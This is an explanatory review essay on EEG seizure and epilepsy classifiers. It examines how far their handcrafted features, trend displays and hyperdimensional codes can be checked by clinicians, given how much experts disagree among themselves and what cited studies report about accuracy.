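# Are Interpretable EEG Classifiers Transparent Enough for Clinical Decisions?

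## What does an EEG classifier do, and what would let a clinician check it?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. Usually a technician fixes electrodes to the scalp, 19 in the standard array, and a screen shows the changing voltages as a stack of wavy lines. Doctors have used EEG in epilepsy since the 1930s. When doctors need more information than a scalp recording provides, mostly when planning epilepsy surgery, surgeons place electrodes on the surface of the brain or inside it. This intracranial EEG (iEEG) gives a cleaner and much more local signal, but only from tissue close to an electrode, and recording typically lasts one to three weeks.

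An EEG classifier is a program that takes a stretch of recording and returns a label, or a probability for each of several labels. The label might be "seizure" or "no seizure", or "epilepsy" for a whole recording. Some developers say that a clinician can check their program, either because people designed the quantities it computes or because someone can decode its internal codes. For example, *Hyperdimensional Computing With Local Binary Patterns* (Burrello, Schindler and colleagues, 2020) describes the codes in its intracranial EEG seizure detector as transparent. What it would mean to check a classifier depends a good deal on how clinicians read EEG unaided and how well they agree with each other.

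### What a reader looks for

A reader of scalp EEG starts with the background. In a relaxed adult with closed eyes, a smooth rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) appears over the back of the head and fades when the eyes open. If all activity stays under 10 microvolts and no electrode has come loose, the reader calls the trace suppressed. Widespread slow waves are normal in deep sleep, but in an awake adult they point to diffuse brain dysfunction. Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, describe this routine in detail.

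Neurologists call activity during a seizure ictal and activity between seizures interictal. Many people with epilepsy produce brief, abnormal interictal discharges. The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN) has six criteria for recognising one: a sharp or spiky shape, a duration different from that of the surrounding waves, asymmetry, a slow wave straight after, disruption of the background, and a spread across the electrodes that suggests a source in the brain. It recommends that a wave meet at least four.

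The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society counts an EEG pattern as a seizure if its discharges average more than 2.5 Hz for at least ten seconds, or if it lasts that long and definitely evolves, meaning that its frequency, shape or location changes at least twice in sequence. So a pattern that speeds up from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2 Hz can qualify, while discharges at a steady 2 Hz do not.

Much of this can be checked, but experts often disagree about it. Jing, Herlopian and colleagues (2020), in *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms*, had nine experts mark possible discharges in 991 routine recordings. They grouped the 87,636 marked waves by shape, took one wave from each group, added 660 control waves, and asked eight experts to vote on whether each was a discharge. On average, two experts gave the same answer 72.4%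 of the time. Chance alone would have produced roughly 46% agreement, so the chance-corrected score, κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.49. On whether a whole recording contained any discharge, κ was 0.69. The single-wave figure probably understates how well experts agree in daily work, because the markers were told to include doubtful waves, and taking one wave per group gives odd shapes as much weight as common ones.

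Experts seem to share a rough idea of what a discharge looks like but differ on how closely a wave must match it to count as one. Jing and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all eight experts' votes at once, using measurements such as a wave's slope and its peak-to-peak voltage. With a separate cut-off for each expert, the model reproduced a median of 80% of the votes, and models fitted to each expert individually did no better to two decimal places.

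Using a checklist did not improve agreement among experts in *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts* (Yuan, Katyal and colleagues, 2025). Nine experts judged the same 200 candidate waves twice, at least 30 days apart, and the second time also ticked which of the six criteria each wave met. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 the first time and 0.47 the second. All nine already knew the criteria, so they may have applied them silently the first time. But that doesn't as easily explain why they disagreed about the individual criteria, where agreement ranged from 0.27 on whether a wave's duration stood out from the background to 0.58 on whether a slow wave followed. This matters for any classifier that gives "asymmetric" or "disrupts the background" as its reason, because two experts can understand the reason and still disagree about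 whether it applies to the wave.

### From voltage to label

Zubler and Tzovara (2023), in *Deep learning for EEG-based prognostication after cardiac arrest*, split classification into two steps. The first extracts features, which are properties of the data that help tell the classes apart, and the second classifies the data using those features. They give the example of a photograph of an animal, where stripes are a feature and "zebra" is a class.

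Ten seconds of EEG from 19 electrodes, sampled 200 times a second, contains 38,000 numbers. A program might reduce them to the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at each electrode, which leaves 95 numbers, and then apply a rule, fitted beforehand to labelled examples, that turns them into a probability of seizure. A cut-off then turns the probability into an alarm or no alarm. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how many false alarms to accept, which is more or less what each human reader does privately.

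Strength in a frequency band is a handcrafted feature, a quantity that the program computes by a formula that a person chose. Handcrafted features draw on decades of EEG reading, but they measure only what somebody thought to measure. The alternative is a learned representation, an encoding of the signal whose form comes from training data. In deep learning, the voltages go directly into a network of many layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. Nobody chose the formulas for the numbers inside the network, so it isn't immediately clear what each one means. Qamar, Lee and Abibullaev (2025), in *Deep learning in intracranial EEG for seizure detection*, argue that manual features limit how well a detector carries over between intracranial EEG datasets, and that learned features can capture subtler patterns. They also list limited interpretability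 among the open problems of deep learning.

A classifier can be hard to interpret even when its features are readable. In a study of critically ill patients that Zubler and Tzovara describe, experts scored the EEG features by eye, and 500 decision trees then voted on each patient's likely outcome. A clinician could understand every input but would find it harder to follow how the trees combined them.

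An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation by which the model reached its output. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) contrasts models whose explanation is the calculation itself with explanation methods that developers apply after training. These methods only approximate the calculation, and two of them can give conflicting explanations of the same model and the same sample.

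Accuracy figures require similar caution. EEG varies a lot between people, so a classifier can do well on new recordings from patients in its training data but badly on recordings from other patients. A patient-independent test uses only people whose recordings were not used in training.

### Three decisions

What a clinician needs to check depends on what is about to happen to the patient.

In intensive care, doctors must decide whether to treat immediately. Barnett and colleagues report that 20% of severely ill patients who undergo EEG monitoring because of altered mental status have seizures, and every further hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death. An unnecessary alarm can also cause harm by leading doctors to escalate treatment. Doctors have little time to study an explanation, and expert judgment is an unreliable benchmark. In Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023),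 *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, 30 experts sorted ten-second segments into seizure, four seizure-like patterns or "other". Pairs of experts agreed on 52% of segments (κ 0.42), and differing thresholds again accounted for most of the variation.

Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, measured how disagreement among expert readers changes the standard used to judge an algorithm. Status epilepticus is seizure activity that goes on for many minutes or keeps recurring. Five experts read all 604 recordings from a ten-electrode headband, and the team then compared the majority decisions of every possible group of three readers. The number of patients with status epilepticus ranged from 4 to 18, depending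 on the group. Measured against the majority of all readers, the headband's algorithm found 7 of 8 cases and wrongly flagged about 36 other recordings. With only eight cases, one changed vote can move the algorithm's sensitivity by more than ten percentage points. The paper lists Ceribell, which makes the headband and the algorithm, among its affiliations.

EEGs recorded in intensive care are hard to read partly because muscle activity contaminates the signal. In *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity*, four epilepsy specialists barely agreed on whether recordings from critically ill patients contained discharges (κ 0.10). After a drug paralysed the patients' muscles, agreement rose to κ 0.51.

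A routine scalp recording, which usually lasts 30 to 60 minutes, helps a clinician decide whether a person has epilepsy. Missing a discharge delays treatment, while reporting one that isn't there leads to unnecessary drugs and delays the search for the real cause. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues consider over-reading the more common and more damaging error, with consequences that can take years to undo. Because this decision is slower, the clinician at least has time to go back and check the trace.

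The third decision, which tissue to remove, is the only one that can't be reversed. About a third of people with focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, continue to have seizures despite the best available drugs, and surgery is an option for some of them. The surgeon would like to remove the epileptogenic zone, the tissue necessary and sufficient to generate the seizures, but no test maps it. Rummel, Abela and colleagues (2015) explain in *Resected Brain Tissue, Seizure Onset Zone and Quantitative EEG Measures* that clinicians usually substitute the seizure onset zone, the area where the first electrical changes of a seizure appear. An expert finds this area by locating an unmistakable seizure on the iEEG and moving backwards in time to the first sustained departure from the background.

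The onset zone has the major advantage of being visible on the recording. But electrodes cover only part of the brain, so the first change they record may come from a seizure that began somewhere between them and then spread. Even an accurately located onset zone may differ from the epileptogenic zone. *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence* describes patients whose seizures continued after surgeons removed the whole presumed zone, apparently because neighbouring tissue could also start seizures.

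Outcome after surgery is therefore the closest thing to a check on where the zone was. Doctors grade it by Engel class, from 1 (free of disabling seizures) to 4 (no worthwhile improvement). If a patient reaches class 1 and stays there, the removed tissue must have included some critical part of the zone, but the surgeon may have removed far more than was necessary. Outcome is also only a rough guide to whether the onset zone was identified correctly. *Cortico‐cortical evoked potentials* cites a group of children in whom surgeons had removed from 25% to 100% of the electrode sites where seizures began, and 68.2% of the children reached class 1.

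Experts also disagree about where a seizure starts. Chinedu-Eneh, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Influences of electrode density on intracranial seizure localisation*, asked six epilepsy specialists to outline the onset zone for ten seizures, each shown as a heatmap on the patient's own brain. The average κ between their outlines was 0.47. When the heatmaps used more densely spaced electrodes, the outlines grew by about a quarter, but the specialists' confidence did not change. The specialists were not reading ordinary traces, so the exact κ may not carry over to the clinic. The disagreement still matters because the edge of the onset zone is the proposed edge of the surgical cut, unless a vital function is in the way.

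### Four tests

Whether a clinician can check a classifier depends on four questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Checking an EEG classifier involves four questions. The first is whether a trained person could find each input in the EEG recording, or at least understand it. The second is whether an explanation faithful to the computation can connect the output to those inputs. The third is whether the inputs behind the output reflect the disease or something that accompanies it, such as a drug, muscle activity or a hospital's equipment. The fourth is whether clinicians make correct decisions more often with the explanation than with the output alone.

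Suppose a developer trains a classifier on people with epilepsy and healthy volunteers, and the model comes to rely on the strength of beta activity (13 to 25 Hz). Any neurologist can see beta activity on a trace and, if the model is a simple weighted sum, easily follow how it produces its output. But doctors prescribe benzodiazepines for seizures, and these drugs markedly increase beta activity. If the patients were taking them and the volunteers were not, the classifier would be detecting the drug rather than epilepsy.

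*Interval analysis of interictal EEG* reports that a simple count of waves in the alpha range, the 8 to 12 Hz band of the resting rhythm, helps to separate people with epilepsy from controls, with an area under the curve of about 0.8 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). That difference may partly reflect medication, since the paper notes that earlier work had found reduced alpha activity in epilepsy, but not notably in untreated patients. However, Abela, Pawley and colleagues (2018), in *Slower alpha rhythm associates with poorer seizure control in epilepsy*, compared 63 patients with 39 healthy people and linked a slower alpha rhythm to worse seizure control, which suggests that the rhythm also carries some information about the disease. Examining the alpha count more closely will not show whether it reflects the drugs or the disease, but testing the model on patients who have not yet started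 treatment might.

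## What do handcrafted EEG features measure, and can a clinician see them on the trace?

Some handcrafted features measure things that clinicians already look for on the trace, such as how tall the waves are or how slow the background is. Others have exact formulas but don't correspond to anything a person can see there. Even a visible feature may rise for several unrelated reasons.

### Height and steepness

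*An Ensemble of Hyperdimensional Classifiers* (Burrello, Benatti and colleagues, 2021) uses mean peak amplitude as one input to a seizure detector for intracranial EEG. This is the average, over one second, of every sample that is higher than the samples just before and after it. For example, if five samples measure 10, 14, 9, 15 and 8 microvolts, the peaks are 14 and 15, so the mean peak amplitude is 14.5 microvolts.

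A reader can easily point to tall waves but doesn't count every tiny bump as a peak, as the formula does. If muscle activity adds a fine ripple to a large slow wave, the ripple creates peaks in the wave's troughs as well as at its crests. The average peak height then falls, although the wave is as tall as before.

The same detector uses line length, the average distance that the trace moves up or down between one sample and the next:

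$$\text{line length} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} |x_t - x_{t-1}|$$

Here $x_t$ is the voltage at sample $t$ and $N$ is the number of steps. The five samples above have steps of 4, 5, 6 and 7 microvolts, so their line length is 5.5. Doubling every voltage doubles the line length to 11.

A faster rhythm also raises line length, because the trace covers the same height more often. A rhythm that swings 100 microvolts from trough to peak three times a second travels 600 microvolts every second, counting both directions. A 50-microvolt rhythm at 6 Hz and a 10-microvolt ripple at 30 Hz have the same line length. The large slow rhythm might be a seizure, and the small ripple might come from a clenched jaw. Burrello and colleagues chose the feature because epileptic activity inside the skull tends to be large or fast. A high value is more ambiguous on the scalp because muscle is much closer to the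 electrodes there.

Papers do not all compute line length the same way. *Real-Time Multi-Channel Epileptic Seizure Detection Exploiting an Ultra-Low-Complexity Algorithm–Hardware Co-Design Approach* defines it as the sum of the steps between consecutive samples, while other definitions use the average. Doubling the sampling rate roughly halves the average but hardly changes the sum, so line lengths from two papers may not be comparable.

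Doctors already work with this feature in an implanted stimulator that responds when it detects abnormal activity. According to *Closed-loop Neurostimulation*, the physician chooses among line-length, area and frequency-band detectors and adjusts their settings. The device stores stretches of the recording around its detections, so the physician can see what triggered it and change the threshold. This makes the feature about as easy to check as any, although the physician still has to judge whether the stored activity was epileptic.

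Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Research on epilepsy detection methods based on interpretable features and machine learning*, instead measure the waves that readers look for. Their program classifies peaks that last 20 to 70 milliseconds and exceed 50 microvolts as spikes, and peaks that last 70 to 200 milliseconds and reach 100 to 200 microvolts as sharp waves. It then computes the energy of each type. A reader could circle each of these peaks on the trace. But the rule covers only size and duration, a small part of the IFCN criteria, so a loose electrode can produce a peak that meets it.

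In one of the two datasets that Sun and colleagues use, the patients' recordings also reach the limits in microvolts more easily than the healthy volunteers' do, whether or not the waves are epileptic. The patients' recordings come from inside the skull, where voltages are usually larger, and the volunteers' come from the scalp.

### Slowing and speed

Slowing of the background is probably where a feature and a neurologist's report match best. The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and the power spectral density $S(f)$ gives the strength of the signal at each frequency $f$. Band power is the total between two frequencies:

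$$P = \int_{f_1}^{f_2} S(f)\,df$$

Doubling the height of the waves in a frequency band quadruples the band's power. *KnowEEG* (Sahota, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) uses six bands: delta (0.5 to 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12), sigma (12 to 16), beta (16 to 30) and gamma (30 to 40). When an awake patient's background slows, delta and theta power rise, and a clinician can count the slow waves on the screen.

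The faster bands are harder to match to the trace. Their edges vary between papers, so a 14 Hz rhythm is sigma for Sahota and colleagues but beta under the 13 to 25 Hz definition. A band can also have power without containing a rhythm. Sharp spikes that repeat three times a second have power at 3, 6, 9, 12 Hz and so on, because a sharp point is partly made up of fast sine waves. A clinician who sees "high beta power" and looks for a beta rhythm may find spikes, muscle activity or the effect of a drug. Many programs also divide each band's power by the total, so the alpha share can rise just because delta activity has shrunk.

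The Hjorth parameters, named after the researcher who proposed them, describe height and speed without a spectrum. With $x'$ for the rate at which the voltage changes, they are

$$\text{activity} = \operatorname{var}(x), \quad \text{mobility} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{var}(x')}{\operatorname{var}(x)}}, \quad \text{complexity} = \frac{\text{mobility}(x')}{\text{mobility}(x)}$$

where var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Activity grows with the height of the waves. Mobility grows with their speed: for a pure sine wave it is $2\pi$ times the frequency, or about 19 at 3 Hz and 63 at 10 Hz. Complexity is exactly 1 for a pure sine wave and higher for a mixture.

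A reader could rank two traces by activity, and usually by mobility, but complexity is harder to judge by eye. Adding a 10-microvolt, 30 Hz ripple to a 100-microvolt, 3 Hz wave raises activity by 1%, mobility by about 40%, and complexity from 1 to about 5, yet the trace looks only slightly fuzzier.

Wavelet energy is similar to band power but retains information about timing. The program compares the signal with short wave-shaped templates at several scales and records a coefficient for how well each template fits at each moment. The energy at scale $j$ is the sum of the squared coefficients, $E_j = \sum_k d_{j,k}^2$, and relative wavelet energy divides this by the total over all scales. Each scale covers roughly one frequency band, so a burst of fast activity raises the energy at a fine scale and slow waves raise it at a coarse one. A reader can often see the activity responsible on the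 trace, but only after someone has converted the scale to hertz.

### Regularity

Entropy measures describe how disorderly a signal is. For permutation entropy, a program slides along the recording and notes only the rank order of a few neighbouring samples. With three samples at a time there are six possible orders. If $P_l$ is the share of positions where order $l$ occurs, then

$$H = -\sum_l P_l \ln P_l$$

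The five samples from the line-length example contain three such groups. The first (10, 14, 9) and third (9, 15, 8) have the same rank order, and the second (14, 9, 15) has a different one. The shares are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an entropy of 0.64, out of a maximum of 1.79 for six equally common orders. Doubling every voltage does not change the entropy, because the rank orders stay the same. A large smooth rhythm gives a low value because its long climbs and falls repeat the same few orders, while irregular muscle activity gives a high value.

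Readers describe traces as rhythmic or irregular, so the idea behind entropy is familiar. But nobody can point to where on the trace the entropy is 0.64, or tell 0.64 from 0.8 by eye. Sometimes the number reflects something easy to see. Sahota and colleagues trained their classifier to tell open eyes from closed eyes, and six of its ten top-ranked per-electrode features were permutation entropies from the back of the head. A neurologist would make the same judgment from the alpha rhythm at those electrodes. The entropies probably reflect that rhythm, but a clinician who saw only the list of features would have to guess that.

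People who build classifiers can misinterpret these measures too. Sample entropy depends on how often stretches of signal that match for a few samples also match at the next one. The more often they do, the more regular the signal and the lower the entropy. *EpilepsyNet-XAI* (2025) reports that sample entropy falls during seizures and interprets this as a loss of regularity, but lower sample entropy indicates a more regular signal.

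Higuchi fractal dimension also measures irregularity and is closely related to line length. The program measures the length of the trace using every sample, then every second sample, then every third, and so on. A smooth curve keeps nearly the same length, which gives a dimension near 1. In random noise, skipping every other sample halves the length, and the dimension approaches 2. *Seizure Detection and Network Dynamics of Generalized Convulsive Seizures* describes line length as a simplification of this kind of measure. Line length is easier to see on the trace, partly because, unlike fractal dimension, it depends on wave height.

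### Relations between electrodes

Connectivity features compare two electrodes, and most of them are practically invisible. Coherence at frequency $f$ is

$$C_{xy}(f) = \frac{|S_{xy}(f)|^2}{S_{xx}(f)\,S_{yy}(f)}$$

where $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$ are the power at each electrode and $S_{xy}$ is the average cross-spectrum, which is large when the two signals keep the same relative timing and size from one stretch of recording to the next. The result lies between 0 and 1. A reader can see two channels rise and fall together in a large seizure. In an ordinary background, nobody can see whether the 9 Hz components of two channels keep a constant delay.

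High coherence doesn't necessarily mean that two brain areas are communicating. A single strong source can reach both electrodes, or the recorder may measure both against the same reference electrode. Developers therefore often use the phase lag index, which also runs from 0 to 1 but stays near 0 when two signals move at the same instant and rises only if one consistently lags behind the other. This removes the effect of a shared source, but also any genuine synchrony without a delay. So one measure can be high while the other is low for the same pair of electrodes, and a clinician can rarely tell from the trace which one to believe.

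The standard 19 scalp electrodes form 171 pairs, so computing coherence for each pair in six frequency bands gives 1,026 values for one stretch of EEG.

### From one feature to eleven thousand

A classifier with a single input is easy to check. *Towards Interpretable Machine Learning in EEG Analysis* (Mortaga, Brenner and Kutafina, 2021) analyzes a program that sorts scalp recordings into normal and abnormal. The program used one minute of signal from one pair of electrodes at the back left of the head, cut it into 11 overlapping pieces and computed 42 wavelet statistics for each piece. Ten small neural networks classified each piece, and a vote across the pieces determined the label for the recording. The best version was right 81% of the time, compared with 54% for guessing.

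They then simplified it step by step. A network with a single node reached 79%, and the same network with only one input reached 77%. Replacing the network with a threshold on that input, the relative wavelet energy at the third scale, still gave 75%. The full system, with ten networks, 42 inputs and two rounds of voting, had scored less than six percentage points higher.

Anyone can follow a threshold, but its input is less clear. At 250 samples per second, the third scale covers roughly 16 to 31 Hz, so the rule depends mainly on the share of beta activity, which sedative drugs and muscle tension can both raise. Mortaga and colleagues suggest replacing the wavelet statistics with more interpretable features, such as frequencies and entropies. Frequencies would help a clinician, but entropies probably wouldn't. During data preparation, the program discards any piece of signal above 100 microvolts,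 which removes artefacts but would also remove sharp waves of the size that Sun and colleagues look for.

KnowEEG, a classifier designed by Sahota and colleagues, computes 783 features for each electrode, from simple averages and peak counts to entropies and frequency measures. For a headset with 14 electrodes, that makes 10,962 features. A statistical test then drops those that don't differ significantly between the classes at the 5% level. Even if none of the features differed between the classes, about 550 would be expected to pass by chance.

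KnowEEG also compares eight connectivity measures and keeps the one that performs best on validation data. Sahota and colleagues use only one measure to make the result easier to interpret, but with 14 electrodes and six bands, a measure such as coherence still adds 546 features. The features then go to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree receives separate random selections of the per-electrode and connectivity features, so that the larger group doesn't dominate the smaller one.

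Each of these features has a name and a formula, and KnowEEG competes well with deep networks. But no clinician could check thousands of values for one patient, so in practice people look at summaries. Sahota and colleagues draw a head map that shows, for each electrode, the sum of its alpha coherence with all the others. With eyes closed, the values are higher across the whole head. The map reduces 91 electrode pairs to 14 values, and they warn that such a summary won't always separate the classes even when the features do.

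*EpilepsyNet-XAI* has far fewer features, 52 for each segment, but its public dataset contains only the computed values for 289,010 segments and no waveforms, so a reader cannot check a value against the trace. Some feature names also suggest more than the formulas measure. The "seizure intensity index" is a general measure computed for all segments, with or without a seizure. For a clinician, a readable name may be worse than an obscure one if it suggests a diagnosis that nobody has made.

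### Looking at features without a classifier

Clinicians can also look at a few features directly. Quantitative EEG (qEEG) software computes them continuously and plots them as trends, so a long recording fits on a few screens. In intensive care, doctors mainly use these displays to find seizures, measure the total time a patient spends seizing, and see whether treatment is working, according to *Utility of Quantitative EEG in Neurological Emergencies and ICU Clinical Practice*.

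The most common display is the spectrogram, which shows time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and power as colour. Amplitude-integrated EEG compresses the height of the waves. In the version that *Non-invasive technology for brain monitoring* describes, a vertical line joins the lowest and highest voltage in each one- or two-second interval, and a seizure appears as a sudden rise. An asymmetry index compares the power at matching electrodes on the left and right. The rhythmicity spectrogram highlights the most rhythmic frequencies, but its formula is proprietary, so a doctor can check the plot only against the trace.

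Readers can learn the typical spectrogram patterns quickly. *Teaching the 6 EEG Spectrogram Patterns Using an Infographic* (Marcinski Nascimento, Westover and Nascimento, 2024) associates regular "flames" of high power with seizures and choppy, irregular ones with artefact, and tells readers always to confirm on the raw EEG. Experts agree well on these patterns. In *A standardized nomenclature for spectrogram EEG patterns*, κ was 0.94 for solid flames and at least 0.75 for every category. Experts who sorted raw EEG segments reached only 0.42, but recognising a flame is easier than deciding whether a patient is having a seizure.

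Several teams have measured how many seizures readers find this way. Swisher, White and colleagues gave specialists, technologists and nurses 15 minutes of training, then showed them 180 one-hour panels from 45 intensive care patients (*Diagnostic Accuracy of Electrographic Seizure Detection by Neurophysiologists and Non-Neurophysiologists*, 2015). Haider, Esteller and colleagues gave experts six-hour recordings from 15 patients, with or without the raw EEG beside the trends (*Sensitivity of quantitative EEG for seizure identification in the intensive care unit*, 2016). In a later study cited in *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring*, 65 intensive care nurses read the trends after brief training. For newborns, Cochrane's August 2025 review, *How accurate is a simplified and easily available electroencephalography (called amplitude-integrated EEG)*, pools studies published up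 to July 2022.

| Source | Readers and display | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swisher and colleagues | 5 neurophysiologists, trends only | 87% of panels with seizures | 39% of panels without |
| Swisher and colleagues | 7 technologists, trends only | 80% of panels with seizures | 20% of panels without |
| Swisher and colleagues | 5 nurses, trends only | 87% of panels with seizures | 38% of panels without |
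| Haider and colleagues | Experts, trends only | 51–67% of seizures | 1 per hour |
| Haider and colleagues | Experts, trends and raw EEG | 63–68% of seizures | 0.5 per hour |
| *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* | 65 nurses, trends | 74% | 8% |
| Cochrane | Mostly specialists, newborns, amplitude-integrated EEG | 71% of babies with seizures | 16% of babies without |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because spotting that an hour contains a seizure is easier than marking each one. Each of Haider and colleagues' groups has a range because the result depends on whether a reader had to time the onset to within 2.5 minutes or one minute.

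The main gain is speed. Experts in the Haider study took a median of 6 minutes to review six hours of trends and 19 minutes to review the raw EEG. In a study that *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* reviews, readers who used a spectrogram to decide where to look got through 24 hours of EEG in 8 minutes instead of 38, and found 87% of the seizures. The nurses in the larger study detected seizures 132 minutes sooner than standard practice did.

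Readers' misses follow fairly directly from what the features measure. Swisher and colleagues found that specialists and technologists did worse when seizures were shorter than 41 seconds or confined to a few electrodes. Their displays averaged each half of the head, which dilutes a small seizure. On Haider and colleagues' screens, ten seconds of EEG occupied about four pixels. One of their patients had 12 brief, low-voltage seizures at about 1 Hz, and readers found 31% of them from the trends but 69% when they could also see the raw trace. Another patient had periodic discharges that sometimes evolved into seizures, and the two looked nearly the same on the trends. One of the three experts who read that patient's raw EEG counted no seizures, so some apparent misses may be ordinary disagreement about what counts as a seizure.

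The newborn results vary the most. Across studies in the Cochrane review, readers detected from 0% to 86% of individual seizures, and the review rates the evidence as low-certainty. In the only two studies where staff read the display live at the bedside, they identified 0% and 57% of the babies with seizures. Readers missed seizures that were short, low in voltage or far from the few electrodes. False alarms came from muscle movement, hiccups, poorly attached electrodes and patting the baby, all of which can raise the amplitude of the trace as a seizure does.

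## How can a learned seizure code be traced back to electrodes?

The seizure detector in the 2020 paper by Burrello and colleagues learns a string of 10,000 random-looking bits that stands for "seizure" in one patient, sometimes from a single seizure. Nobody could read this string directly, as they could the formula someone chose for a handcrafted feature. The team still calls its codes transparent because a program can undo the arithmetic that builds them, and argues that this helps locate the brain region that generates the seizures.

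A program can partly reverse the arithmetic that produces the code. But the team did not get its localisation results that way, and the evidence for them is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

### Turning voltages into symbols

The detector uses 512 samples per second from each intracranial electrode. It records a 1 for each sample whose voltage is higher than the previous sample's, and a 0 otherwise. Six consecutive bits form a local binary pattern, and the detector treats each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns as a symbol.

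Adding 12 and 13 to the five samples from the line-length example gives the seven needed for six comparisons: 10, 14, 9, 15, 8, 12 and 13 microvolts. The voltage goes up, down, up, down, up and up, so the pattern is 101011. The pattern contains no information about the height of the waves, so multiplying every voltage by 100 leaves it unchanged, and the nearly flat sequence 10, 11, 10, 11, 10, 11, 12 has the same pattern.

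Each symbol covers about 12 milliseconds, or roughly two pixels on a screen that shows ten seconds of EEG across 1,920 pixels, so a reader can't find individual symbols on an ordinary trace. The count of each symbol is more meaningful. Between seizures the signal is close to random and the symbols occur about equally often. During a seizure the waves are typically slow and lopsided, and a single symbol tends to dominate.

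For example, a smooth wave might repeat four times a second, rising for a quarter of each cycle and falling for the rest. Each cycle lasts 128 samples, so the voltage rises for 32 steps and falls for 96. Of the 128 patterns in a cycle, 91 (71%) are 000000 and 27 are 111111. From that count, a clinician could reasonably infer a slow rhythm with long descents, but not whether it measured 20 microvolts or 2,000.

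Only the direction of each step counts, so a ripple too small to notice can break up these long runs if it is steep enough. In the 2020 detector, two equal samples count as a 0, so the flat signal from a dead electrode produces the same 000000 as a steady fall. *A Primer on Hyperdimensional Computing for iEEG Seizure Detection* (2021), a tutorial from the same epilepsy centre in Bern, counts equal samples as a 1, so a dead electrode looks like a steady climb. Before the analysis, the Bern team identified channels with continuous artefacts by eye and removed them, which would catch a permanently dead electrode but perhaps not one that fails for a few seconds.

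Pattern length had little effect on detection when Burrello and colleagues varied it from four to eight bits. Average accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.4%, and they chose six bits, which scored highest.

### Combining symbols into one long code

Before any training, the program draws a random string of 10,000 bits, a hypervector, for each of the 64 symbols and for each of the patient's electrodes. These strings never change. To compare two of them, the program computes the normalised Hamming distance, the share of positions at which they differ:

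$$\Delta(X,Y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} |X_k - Y_k|$$

where $d$ is the number of bits. Identical strings have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones a distance of about 0.5. With 10,000 bits, the distance between two random strings almost always falls between 0.485 and 0.515, so even a distance of 0.45 is strong evidence that two strings are related.

The program combines hypervectors in two ways. One is binding, which links an electrode to the symbol it is currently producing. Binding uses exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, with four bits instead of 10,000, if the electrode's string is 0110 and the symbol's is 1100, the bound string is 1010. The bound string resembles neither input, but applying XOR with the electrode's string again recovers the symbol's string, 1100.

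Bundling merges several strings into one by a majority vote at each position. The strings 1100, 1010 and 0110 give 1110, which matches each of them at three of the four positions. So a bundle resembles each string merged into it, unlike a bound string.

At every sample, the program binds each electrode to its current symbol and bundles the results:

$$S = [E_1 \oplus C_{(1)} + E_2 \oplus C_{(2)} + \dots + E_n \oplus C_{(n)}]$$

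Here $E_j$ is the string for electrode $j$, $C_{(j)}$ is the string for the symbol at that electrode, and the square brackets stand for the majority vote. The program then bundles the 256 strings from half a second of recording into a summary, $H$. With 64 electrodes, half a second contains 16,384 symbols of six bits each, or 98,304 bits, and $H$ has only 10,000, so the summary must lose some information.

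Learning requires only more bundling. The program bundles the summaries from 40 seconds between seizures into an interictal prototype vector, and those from 10 to 30 seconds of a seizure into an ictal one. It labels each new half-second by whichever prototype is closer. It raises an alarm when enough of the last ten labels, which cover five seconds, are ictal. The threshold is eight, nine or ten labels, depending on the patient.

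### How well the code detects seizures

Burrello and colleagues tested the detector on 99 recordings from 16 patients, each with 36 to 100 electrodes. It detected 96.01% of the test seizures, on average 15.9 seconds after the expert-marked onset, and correctly labelled 94.84% of the interictal windows. For ten patients, one or two training seizures were enough for a perfect score.

The averages cover large differences between patients. The detector correctly labelled only 49.9% of interictal windows in patient 7 and about 80% in patient 3. The number of training seizures varied from one to six per patient, and the team split each patient's seizures into training and test sets, with no separate set for choosing such settings. If they chose the number of training seizures after seeing the test results, the reported performance is somewhat inflated. The program also trains a new model for each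 patient, so none of these tests is patient-independent.

Each recording also included only three minutes before the seizure, too little to estimate how often false alarms would occur in daily use. In *Laelaps*, Burrello, Cavigelli and colleagues (2019) tested a stricter version that requires ten "ictal" labels in a row and a large enough gap between the two distances. They used 2,656 hours of recordings from 18 patients. The program detected 79 of 92 unseen seizures, with no false alarms in 1,357 hours. That is impressive, but the team counted only a few lead seizures for two patients who had 60 and 70 short ones, and the detector missed every test seizure in one of them.

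An independent comparison suggests that the symbols themselves aren't especially good at detecting seizures. In *Systematic Assessment of Hyperdimensional Computing for Epileptic Seizure Detection*, Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2021) built hypervector detectors from eight types of input and tested them on the Bern recordings and on scalp EEG from 24 people in Boston. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were correct. Before smoothing, inputs that included amplitude did best and local binary patterns did much worse. On the Bern data, F1 ranged from 16.3% to 77.7% across the inputs. After they applied a five-second majority vote and merged detections less than 30 seconds apart, the range narrowed to between 82.8% and 90.7%.

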